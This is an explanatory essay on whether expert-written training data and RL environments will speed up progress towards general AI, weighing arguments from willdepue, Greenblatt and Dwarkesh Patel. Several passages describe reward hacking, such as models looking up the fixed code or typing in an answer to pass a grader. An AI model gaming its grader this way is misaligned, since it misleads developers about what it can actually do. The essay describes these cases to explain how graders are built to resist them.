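# Using human experts to bootstrap general AI: would it speed up progress?

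## How experts' work enters AI training, and what a speed-up would mean

AI companies pay doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other skilled people to write examples, set tasks and grade answers, then train AI models on the results. Some people in and around the industry expect this to speed up progress towards general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do.

The examples, tasks, answers and gradings that experts produce are called expert data. They matter more than they did a few years ago because AI companies have changed how they train models. Between 2018 and 2023, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the main method was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large collection of text. Much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1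 to its GPT-4 came from doing a million times more pre-training. The text was already on the internet, so companies didn't have to commission it. Since then, companies have put more of their compute (the calculation used to train or run a model) into reinforcement learning, or RL, in which a model tries a task many times and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. There is no ready-made supply of RL tasks comparable to the text on the internet, so people have to build most of them from scratch, as the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026).

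### One task, from text to trained skill

In an invented example, a junior analyst at a bank receives the accounts of a garden tool company and has to build a spreadsheet that estimates the company's worth. The company will bring in $10 million of spare cash in each of the next five years, and that amount will then grow by 2% a year forever. The bank discounts future money at 10% a year. The first five payments are worth $37.9 million today. All later payments are worth 10 × 1.02 / (0.10 − 0.02) = $127.5 million at the end of year five, or $79.2 million today, so the company is worth about $117.1 million. An analyst who forgets to discount the second sum gets $165.4 million, which looks just as plausible.

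Pre-training data include textbooks, guides to formulas and some finished spreadsheets, so a pre-trained model can explain discounting and write out the formula. The data show far less of how a banker builds a spreadsheet, such as which figures she enters first, what she checks, and when she goes back to change an assumption. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives nearly the same example, in which training data show finished financial models in Excel but never the process of building one.

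A demonstration, which is a worked example for the model to imitate, fills that gap. A former banker builds the garden-tool spreadsheet while software records every step. Training then proceeds much as before, but on narrower material. The model predicts the next step in the record, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the banker's actual step more probable. This is called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers for such demonstrations under the name Project Mercury, which Forethought cites as a sign of where the field is heading.

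The fullest public account of the next stage comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, some at start-ups that sell training tasks and some at AI laboratories. They describe an RL environment as the actions a model can take and the setting that determines what each action does. For the valuation, engineers would build a working copy of a spreadsheet program and load the accounts into it. Each task then consists of an instruction and a grader, which scores the model's attempt. In one of their examples, the model must make a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. The same copy can be used for hundreds of tasks.

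The banker also writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, because a model graded only on the final number could get full marks by finding it somewhere and typing it in. The rubric might give points for cash flows calculated by formulas linked to the accounts, for discounting the later sum back to today, for a result within 1% of $117.1 million, and for a note defending the 2% growth rate. A program can check the number, and another language model can read the spreadsheet and grade the rest against the rubric.

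Now the model makes, say, 64 attempts, and two succeed. Some RL methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task. In a simplified version, each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0. The method then subtracts the group's average, about 0.03, which leaves each success with +0.97 and each failure with −0.03. Training makes the steps in the two successful attempts more probable and the steps in the others slightly less probable. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

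For this reason, the difficulty of a task matters about as much as its subject. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One described a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model learns to solve some of the 0% tasks as training goes on. The same person thought that a company might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If every attempt at a task fails, the task may be broken, unless a second expert has solved it without seeing the answer.

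The same arithmetic explains why companies still want demonstrations. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has about a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If imitating experts first raises its success rate to three in a hundred, that chance rises to about 86%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that RL finds good attempts and trains on them, so the model must already have some chance of finding the solution, and that expert examples in each field supply that chance.

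Much of the labour goes into preventing reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the work. In programming tasks, for example, models have looked up the later version of the code that contained the fix. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and that a grader rarely has it at the first try. Once an environment works, a company can reuse it for later models. The company can also use the recorded attempts in what Kourabi and Patel call mid-training, a further round of next-word prediction on chosen material.

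### The experts' jobs

Kourabi and Patel report that software engineers build the environment, while finance professionals, doctors and lawyers design the tasks, write the expected solutions, help specify the scoring and sometimes grade the model's answers. Most of these experts are part-time or full-time contractors, recruited through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, and their contracts usually last at least a quarter. At the start of 2026, people still wrote most scoring rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

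Mercor's job listings support this. In the summer of 2026, its *Investment Banking Expert* listing sought bankers with at least five years' experience to invent scenarios around acquisitions worth more than $1 billion, produce reference valuation models and pitch books, and write rubrics that distinguish a practising banker's judgement from textbook recall. The listing calls the product "evaluation tasks", so some of it may be used only to test models, not to train them, though both uses require much the same work. An employee at one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps ten or twenty to one, but this is one person's impression of one company's orders. An older Mercor listing with the same title, from about a year before, required only two years at a top firm and experience in financial modelling or a related skill.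 It offered ten hours a week on a project for a leading AI laboratory.

Mercor offers clinicians similar work. Its *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* page lists comparing AI answers, writing model answers and patient cases, drafting rubrics, and designing hard tests in which the history is incomplete or the diagnosis uncertain. Some of the jobs are much more basic. Dwarkesh came across openings for turning old documents into polished Word files.

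Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. By early 2026, the growth was in office work, such as expense reports, customer databases, spreadsheets, and slides. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and being skilled at prompting models matter more for creating tasks than knowing machine learning. Another said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A researcher at a smaller laboratory worried that some contractors secretly use a language model to do the job, so the company pays expert rates for the model's output.

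### Making the data and improving the method

A banker who writes a hundred more valuation tasks adds training data. If a researcher then discovers that four narrow rubric items train a model better than one overall mark, she makes all the banker's tasks more useful for training, and the doctors' and lawyers' tasks as well, without writing any new ones.

Companies hire separately for this second kind of work. In January 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* to build tools that compare methods of scoring across fields, catch reward hacks, and test new rubric designs on small models before anyone uses them on large ones. Other Anthropic jobs involve working more closely with the experts. The *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* designs RL environments for office work, including "creating financial models", and builds the platform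 on which domain experts write tasks. The *Research Engineer, Domain Scaling* chooses valuable tasks in finance, healthcare and law, designs the scoring, and manages the outside suppliers. One person may therefore do both kinds of work.

Experts' contributions are easy to confuse with researchers', because both can improve data. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Dwarkesh suggested that expert data underlies most of today's AI progress. Greenblatt replied that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because companies know better which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems now do much of the building. He would also count better filtering of internet text as a gain in method, since researchers can work on it using computers, without experts. Whoever is right about the proportions, the researchers'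 contribution has to be subtracted from a measured improvement in data before the rest can be credited to experts such as bankers and doctors.

### What kind of data is short

Forethought divides shortages of data into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what the company already has, at the same level, such as another thousand valuation exercises. Quality means data that teach the same skills to a higher average standard, such as a senior banker's worked valuations in place of a student's. Removing bad examples also raises quality, without new work from experts. Coverage means examples of skills or knowledge that are missing from the data. If a company has ten thousand finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one, more finished spreadsheets won't fill that gap.

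Experts can help with all of these, but the case for paying them looks strongest for coverage, because much professional know-how has never reached the internet. The blogger willdepue goes furthest, arguing in *A Stargate for Data* that the speed at which AI automates the economy depends directly on how fast companies can collect data about it. Unlike coverage, quality has a limit, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling: the best data that anyone can readily draw from human experts and the things they have built. Hiring better bankers, for example, improves the data only until the best available bankers have been hired.

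### Three senses of "speed up"

People who argue about whether expert data will speed up AI are often making different comparisons, and separating these resolves much of the disagreement.

- **Sense 1:** progress is faster than it would be with less expert data.
- **Sense 2:** progress becomes faster than the present trend.
- **Sense 3:** expert data starts a process that AI then continues with little human help.

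Sense 1 can hold while sense 2 fails. Suppose the best model gains 10 points a year on a test of office skills, 6 from more compute and better methods and 4 from expert data. This year the companies hire twice as many experts, but the easy tasks have been used up, so the larger workforce still adds 4 points.

| | Compute and methods | Expert data | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 6 | 4 | 10 |
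| This year, twice the experts | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| This year, no experts | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| This year, if the experts' effect doubled | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Without the experts, the model would have gained 6 points instead of 10, so they sped up progress in sense 1. They didn't speed it up in sense 2, because the trend is still 10 points a year. Only the last row would count as a speed-up in that sense. These sums are simpler than real training, where the inputs depend on one another. RL compute is largely wasted without good tasks, for example, so removing the experts might reduce the gain by more than 4 points. That would strengthen the case for a speed-up in sense 1 but not in sense 2.

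Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) applies this reasoning to the real trend. The post credits better RL environments with a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 and expects them to keep mattering, but it rejects the inference that progress will therefore beat the trend. It argues that long, steady trends consist of many hard-won advances, each of which looks to people inside a company as if it will beat the trend, and that progress would slow without them. Sense 2 would require something more specific, for instance that companies had so far gained little from good environments and that these were a much better use of money than their other spending. In September 2025 Redwood Research saw little public evidence for that. Progress could still be fast if sense 2 failed. Extending the trend of the time gave AI systems that, within three years,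 could complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

The word "bootstrap" properly describes only sense 3. In the spreadsheet case, a model that had learned from the bankers would train its successor by inventing new companies, writing their accounts, setting the valuation tasks and drafting the rubrics, with little or no help from the bankers. Redwood Research thinks a loop of this kind could accelerate progress, but expects AI to help people build mediocre environments well before it builds good ones alone, and sees no particular reason to expect a sudden threshold. The loop might also leave the rate of progress unchanged. If models took over all the task-writing in the table above and still added 4 points a year, expert data would have started a process that no longer needed experts, and the company would have saved their fees, but general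 AI would arrive no sooner.

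## The case that expert work will speed up AI progress

The fullest argument for a speed-up is in willdepue's *A Stargate for Data*, an essay calling for a data-collection effort as ambitious as the industry's spending on computing. He declares no stake in any company that sells data. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI models improve when companies increase the size of the model and the amount of training data together, and the free data is running out. Only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text exist, a token being a word or piece of a word. Hard RL tasks that companies can take from the internet are running short too.
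2. Pre-training and RL, as they exist now, can teach a model most economically valuable tasks if the data exists, provided that compute keeps growing and methods improve a little.
3. For much of this work, the data isn't on the public internet. It sits in private files or in people's heads.
4. Nobody can count on finding a method that learns from far less data, and no method can learn from information that nobody has recorded.
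5. Companies can get the missing data by licensing private collections and by paying experts to produce what doesn't yet exist.

How fast AI automates the economy depends on how fast companies collect data about the economy, so more expert work speeds up automation.

If this is right, expert data speeds up AI in sense 1, because there would be less progress without it. For progress to beat its present trend (sense 2), the rate at which companies collect useful data must also grow faster than before. In willdepue's view there is plenty of room for that, because the industry has spent heavily on compute without making rapid progress on the data it lacks. He makes no claim about sense 3. He writes that self-improving AI would be welcome, but that automating the economy doesn't have to wait for it.

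### How much public text is left

The figure of 300 trillion matches an estimate from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The derivation is in the full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first posted in 2022 and later revised. They start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and assume 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to help a model, and they conclude from filtering experiments that between 10% and 40% of it is usable. They then treat training on the same text several times as equivalent to having three to five times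 as much of it. For instance, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and tripling that gives 306 trillion.

The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeats, which willdepue doesn't mention. This example has only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The estimate has also changed a great deal. In 2022 the same researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected companies to use it all by 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked collections, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Other experiments showed that repeating text does little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Villalobos and colleagues now expect companies to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's page still gave these figures in May 2026.

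Public text is finite and companies are using more of it, but sources disagree about how close the limit is. Companies may have reached it already, or it may be several years away. In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, the largest would hold about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and says training sets are already approaching that limit. But *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says training sets typically range up to 20 trillion tokens, so either companies are using text outside the high-quality class or the 10 trillion estimate is too low. Dwarkesh estimates that the most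 advanced models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress at once. Companies could train larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

Experts couldn't write enough to replace public text. A person who writes 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year produces about 2.5 million tokens. A million such people would produce 2.5 trillion a year, less than 1% of Epoch's figure. The case for experts therefore has to rest on their ability to record kinds of work that public text leaves out. Even ten times as many web pages might contain no record of a banker building a valuation.

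### What the internet leaves out

To support his third premise, willdepue writes that the fields where models do badly are almost always ones with little on the web, where data is private, expensive or missing. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 after eight months, makes a similar argument in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He thinks most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. One of his examples is complex bioinformatics analysis, where even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. Ho now sells datasets for this kind of work, so he gains if AI companies agree with him.

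A better learning method would help with only some of this. If a model could learn a subject from one textbook, as a student might, instead of the hundreds it needs today, it would need fewer worked examples to learn to value the garden tool company. But its training data still wouldn't include the rule that this bank never assumes growth above 2%, if that rule exists only in a senior banker's head.

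A reader commenting on willdepue's essay suggests getting around the problem by building models that keep learning after release, inside the company that has the knowledge. A new analyst learns the bank's rule this way, perhaps by breaking it once. If models could do the same, AI companies would have less need to commission the data in advance. In the essay, willdepue argues that fundamental advances of this kind are slow and unpredictable, while the current approach already works.

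The fifth premise covers much more than paid experts. Companies could also buy businesses for their data, learn from how people use consumer products, or persuade firms to stop deleting old records. Trask and Strahm also treat the shortage as a problem of access to data in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*. If a bank licensed ten years of finished valuations and related emails to an AI company, the company could hire fewer bankers to write new valuations.

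Experts are harder to replace where work leaves no record, or where someone has to judge what a model has done. As Ho points out, even a good record of a person's work shows only one route to the result. A grader can't tell from that record whether a different route would have been good or bad. An expert, such as a banker, often can, though Ho argues more broadly that much work depends so heavily on context that it's hard to turn into a scored task.

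### Whether present methods are enough

Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, made the second premise's claim about office work in May 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he said that the "current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work" given enough of the right kinds of data. He was talking about what would happen if methods stalled, which he didn't expect. His colleague Trenton Bricken had just argued that AI should automate office jobs within five years even then, and even if people had to teach the model every task individually. Douglas agreed that this would easily be worth the money, given the salaries at stake. Both men work for a company that sells AI models, and the episode's sponsors included Scale, which sells training data.

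The claim rests on what RL had already done. It had taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human. Years later, according to Douglas, it gave language models expert-level reliability in competitive programming and mathematics, where a model gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded. He saw no limit to how complex a task models could learn if the signal was clear enough, although he accepted that there was no evidence they could learn as quickly as people.

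Dwarkesh challenged the claim and asked what sort of data Douglas had in mind. Douglas said that if a company could pre-train a model on "every screen in America", the model would already know how to get through long pieces of work. RL could then reward a simple final result, such as a website that stays up and that people like. A model pre-trained on today's internet would need rewards for much smaller steps, which makes training slower and more laborious.

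Success in programming and games can't show that this would work for most office jobs. When Dwarkesh asked why models had improved so much more at programming than at other things, Douglas's first reason was that code can be tested, while there is no equivalent test for a great essay. willdepue thinks models would surely be as good at accounting, many medical tasks and legal advice as they are at programming if they had the same data coverage. But programming had both plentiful data and easy checking, so its success doesn't show how good data alone would make models at law or accounting. Expert rubrics can supply some of the missing checks. A proper test would require giving a model as much data in one of these fields as it has had in programming and comparing the results, but neither willdepue nor Douglas cites one.

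Even if present methods are enough, the work could take a long time. In the same interview, Dwarkesh asked whether companies would have to build a special environment for every skill, and whether this would take a decade. Douglas replied that it was a question of efficiency, and that a company has to choose how much to spend on human guidance and how much on compute. He thought it very likely that AI would be able to take over a white-collar worker's job within two years, and almost certain within five. But present methods could be enough whether progress is fast or slow, so the claim that they are enough is not by itself a reason to expect progress to beat the trend.

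### Why more compute makes good tasks more valuable

Expert work may become more valuable to AI companies as they spend more on compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Dwarkesh discloses that he is an investor in Mechanize. Besiroglu also worked on Epoch's estimate of public text.

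Suppose a carelessly built valuation task wastes half the compute spent on it, because its grader gives full marks to spreadsheets with the answer typed in. A banker could fix the task for $500. If all the model's attempts cost $100 in compute, the repair saves $50 and isn't worth making. If they cost $2,400, roughly what Erdil and colleagues expected a task would soon use over its lifetime, the same repair saves $1,200, which makes the banker's work worth 24 times as much.

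Compute can also replace expert work. In the 2025 interview, Douglas said that a company could pay people to guide the model or let it keep trying until it found its own way, as long as there was a good enough reward at the end. This is consistent with the argument that compute and expert work are complements. When a task has a working grader, a company may well use extra attempts instead of buying a demonstration. But when the grader is broken, extra attempts mostly teach the model to exploit it.

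Complementarity supports sense 1 more strongly than sense 2. Erdil and colleagues predict that companies will increase spending per task on data and compute in proportion, which could be what it takes to keep the present trend going. Progress would beat the trend if companies had been spending far too little on tasks and then caught up, but only until the balance was right.

AI companies appear to spend much more on compute than on data. Douglas observed in 2025 that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had much higher revenue than Scale. In their 2024 estimate, Villalobos and colleagues noted a large gap in spending at leading laboratories, which they expected to reverse if data became the bottleneck. However, this gap doesn't prove that companies are short of data, because they may simply need to spend less on data than on compute. It would be more useful to compare what another million dollars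 would achieve if spent on tasks with what it would achieve if spent on compute, but neither source does this.

### Why wasteful training can still pay

Models need far more practice than people do. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the most advanced models train on up to about a million times as many. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with RL can attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

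He argues that companies can afford this because a model has to learn a skill only once. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. She could also work on only one project at a time. A company can amortise the one-off cost of training a model, or spread it, over billions of sessions, so the training cost per session is very small.

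Suppose a bank spends $100,000 training an analyst who completes 2,000 valuations in her career, and an AI company spends $100 million teaching a model the same skill. The analyst's training costs $50 per valuation. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, its training also costs $50 per valuation after 2 million valuations, and $1 per valuation after 100 million.

The cost per task is higher for rare skills. If the world needs only 10,000 valuations of a certain type of mine, the same $100 million comes to $10,000 for each one. The argument therefore favours tasks that many people do in much the same way. Dwarkesh similarly distinguishes common tasks, which companies can cover in training, from jobs that regularly involve problems far from anything in the data. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028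 than it is now.

Amortisation explains why companies might keep paying for expert data even if models never learn more efficiently. This supports the case for sense 1, because experts can keep contributing. It doesn't show that their contribution will grow, and teaching models this way could be slow even if it is very profitable.

### Why the last missing data can be worth most

According to willdepue, an extra dataset becomes more valuable as models become more capable, even as companies move from common skills to obscure ones. He compares this to "O-ring logic" in economics, where one bad part can make all the others useless because every part has to work. The term refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

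Suppose a valuation has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. The model gets each step right half the time without expert data and 99% of the time with it. When the bankers provide data for the first step, the share of correct valuations rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. When they provide data for the tenth, after covering the other nine, it rises from 46% to 90%. The bankers may have done the same amount of work on each step, but the last batch of data makes the model usable.

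This is why willdepue thinks a dataset that improves a model by only 1% can justify a very high collection cost, if the model can then do the whole job instead of nearly all of it. He sees early confirmation in the market, where demand has shifted towards rarer expertise while data companies' revenues have kept growing. The growth shows that AI companies expect the data to be valuable, but it could also mean that the easy data has run out and the rest costs more to make.

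Of these arguments, this one supports sense 2 most directly. If experts worked through the steps at a constant pace, the model would complete almost no valuations for a long time and then suddenly complete most of them. The effect would probably be less dramatic in a real office, where an analyst can do the tenth step herself and benefit from the model much earlier. Jobs would also reach their last step at different times. If a few did so every month, the number of automated jobs across the economy would grow steadily, without accelerating.

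### Automating jobs and general intelligence

In one respect, willdepue claims less than people who expect expert data to lead to general AI. He thinks existing methods can take on most economically valuable work while remaining far from much of what people expected of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He compares this work to chess, which people thought required general intelligence to play well until chess engines showed that it didn't. He expects the same to prove true of software, mathematics and the great majority of the economy, with physical work about three years behind.

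A model taught enough separate jobs might eventually count as general AI, but it would depend on someone having covered each job in advance. It might value companies, audit accounts and draft contracts, yet need a new group of experts when a change in the law created a kind of work that nobody had recorded. A person in the same office could learn that work by reading the new rules and making a few mistakes. Automating many existing jobs would therefore support willdepue's claim, but it wouldn't show that AI could learn new kinds of work as a person does.

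As Dwarkesh describes it, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find methods that learn as efficiently as people do. This would be a speed-up in sense 3, and expert data would need to cover only one profession well. Dwarkesh leaves open whether models that themselves need so much data could find such methods.

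## The main arguments against expecting a speed-up

The main sceptics accept that expert data improves AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, thinks the current rate of progress already includes this improvement. Dwarkesh and the AI researcher Beren Millidge think general AI can't be close if models need so much help from experts. Another argument is that a model trained on experts' work can't become much better than the experts.

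### Greenblatt's trend argument

Greenblatt wrote the Redwood Research post of September 2025 in reply to people who expected a jump in AI's abilities. They thought companies had spent heavily on compute for RL but had trained on poor tasks, so models would improve suddenly once companies had good ones. In full, his argument is:

1. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances. To people inside a company, many of these look big enough to beat the trend.
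2. Better RL environments were among the advances behind the progress of late 2024 and 2025.
3. Companies will keep making advances of this size, because they put exponentially more effort into looking for them.
4. There is little public evidence that the next improvement in environments will be much bigger than the advances before it.

Better environments will therefore probably keep progress on its trend without pushing it higher.

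This is an argument against a speed-up in sense 2 only. A company always needs some promising way to improve its models to stay on the trend, and Greenblatt would take it as a bad sign if nobody had one.

Greenblatt counts perhaps two large breaks in trend in about 20 years. One began with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that showed what neural networks could do at a larger scale. The other, which he is less sure about, came when companies scaled up pre-training from GPT-1 onwards. This is a rate of about one a decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or one every twenty. At one a decade, the chance of a break within any three years is about 26%, and better environments are only one possible cause.

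Some of Greenblatt's opponents say companies put little effort into the quality of environments until recently, so the gains are still to come. Greenblatt replies that the extra money and staff have to come from other projects, which were probably almost as useful. If a company drops a project that would have added 2 points to a model's score and builds environments that add 3, its net gain is 1 point. Companies have always moved resources in this way, and the trend already includes the results.

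That reply is convincing if companies can move resources easily. But a company may have plenty of money but few people who know how to build a good environment, or few chances to test one in a full-sized training run. It could then spend too little on environments for years and gain a lot when it catches up. Greenblatt accepts this is possible but considers it unlikely.

Others expect rapid progress once AI builds good environments for itself. Greenblatt expected this help to arrive gradually, and by September 2025 he had seen little sign that it had sped up progress over the previous year.

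A different objection is that companies have been botching their training runs and will improve sharply when they stop. Greenblatt agrees that they botch runs but expects this to continue, because a company gets only one or a few attempts at a run of the largest size, often on new machines, and by the time it has learned to do the run properly it is preparing a bigger one. Even if the botching stopped, he estimates that making a run four times as effective would add only about half a year of progress. He finds it hard to imagine a larger gain, since a company could always train at a quarter of the size until it had solved its problems. The gain would also come only once. A model that normally improves by 10 points a year would improve by 15 in the year of the fix and by 10 in the year after.

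In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Greenblatt also considered a rumour that this came from a breakthrough in checking answers that have no simple test. Such a breakthrough could matter a great deal for expert data, because much professional work is hard to score. Greenblatt guessed that it was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same technique.

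He expects progress to continue on its existing trend, which is already fast. He thinks better environments will keep driving that trend, though improved ways of making them may contribute more than higher spending. He also allows that the trend could level off or steepen for reasons unrelated to environments.

### Was he right about 2026?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem at length before they answer.

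GPT-5 came out a month before Greenblatt's post, so it makes a convenient dividing line.

| Period | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini, 136.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The rate hardly changed, as Greenblatt predicted, but the measurement isn't very precise. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the true rate in the second period could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 points a year. The rate also depends on the dates chosen. The best score barely moved between August and October 2025, and starting the second period in October gives a rate of about 18.

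The index also can't show why the rate stayed the same. Better environments may have kept progress going while other sources of improvement ran out, as Greenblatt would expect, or they may have contributed very little.

Older scores on the same index are a reason not to trust trends too much. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose by only about 3 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning, over a longer period, at 6 points a year. A prediction of more of the same, made in the summer of 2024 using Greenblatt's argument, would have been badly wrong within months. Greenblatt wrote that RL and reasoning models had "probably caused somewhat above trend progress", which looks like an understatement on this index, though he pays more attention to software engineering than to general scores. Still, the change in 2024 came from a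 new way of training models. A larger supply of expert tasks for the same kind of training is a less obvious reason to expect the trend to change again.

Software progress does seem to have beaten expectations. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecaster's predictions from the start of 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster guessed 24 hours, to allow for a recent acceleration, but soon decided that this was too low. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly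 because METR had switched to a new version of its test.

Greenblatt revised his view in April 2026, reporting in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that progress in some areas had been much faster than he expected. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on work that takes a person years or even decades.

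This counts partly against his earlier argument. Good RL tasks are easiest to build where answers are easy to check, and progress there was faster than the trend. It's less clear that the tasks caused the faster progress. A reader replying to the same LessWrong post argued that models do well on these enormous projects mainly because the work is easy to split among many helpers who each know little about the whole. The same models might do much worse on a long project that one person has to keep in mind all at once.

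Even a real acceleration might not last. In one scenario in *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years, then every 7 months again, as before. At the end of the two years, models could do tasks about ten times as long as they could have otherwise. Progress would then stay two years ahead of the old schedule but would be no faster than before the acceleration. Expert data could have a similar effect if companies are now using up a backlog of easily built tasks. That would be a speed-up in sense 2 for as long as the backlog lasted.

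### Dwarkesh's dilemma

A new analyst at a bank doesn't have to practise with every program she might ever use before her first day. She learns the bank's software when she needs it. AI companies have to prepare their models much more thoroughly, and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks this tells us how far away general AI is. His argument is a dilemma:

1. AI companies are teaching models a large number of specific skills before release, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
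2. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, or they won't.
3. If they will, teaching them these skills beforehand is pointless.
4. If they won't, general AI isn't near, because most jobs depend on knowledge that a worker can pick up only by doing them.

Either way, expert data does little to bring general AI closer.

Dwarkesh takes general AI to mean something like AI that can completely automate 95% of office and other knowledge jobs, and he expects it in the next decade or two. His argument is compatible with expert data making models better at particular tasks, and so with some speed-up in sense 1. But he argues that better scores on those tasks don't mean faster progress towards general AI, and his argument makes a speed-up in sense 3 look unlikely too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with him that the inability to keep learning is a serious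 obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Dwarkesh illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said part of her recent work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of white blood cell, or just looked like one. She thought AI would struggle with this. An AI researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

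They may both have been right. If a classifier needs 5,000 labelled dots and the biologist can label one every five seconds, she can finish in about seven hours. An engineer might then need two weeks to train and test the classifier. That would be well worth doing for a large hospital group with millions of slides. But this lab prepares its slides in its own way and may change its method next spring, and each of the biologist's dozens of other small tasks would need its own training project. A new assistant could learn this task in an afternoon, perhaps from a remark about which shapes to ignore. Dwarkesh thinks people are worth employing because they can learn this way, and that nobody can automate even one whole job by listing its skills in advance.

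The third premise is the easiest to attack. Teaching skills in advance can be worthwhile even if models will learn them on the job in a few years, because the company can sell the trained model in the meantime. It may also be more efficient to teach a common skill once than for a million copies of a model to learn it separately. Dwarkesh accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) argues more bluntly that training on more data clearly works and learning on the job doesn't yet. Even if it did, a model might lose what it had learned when its maker replaced it two months later.

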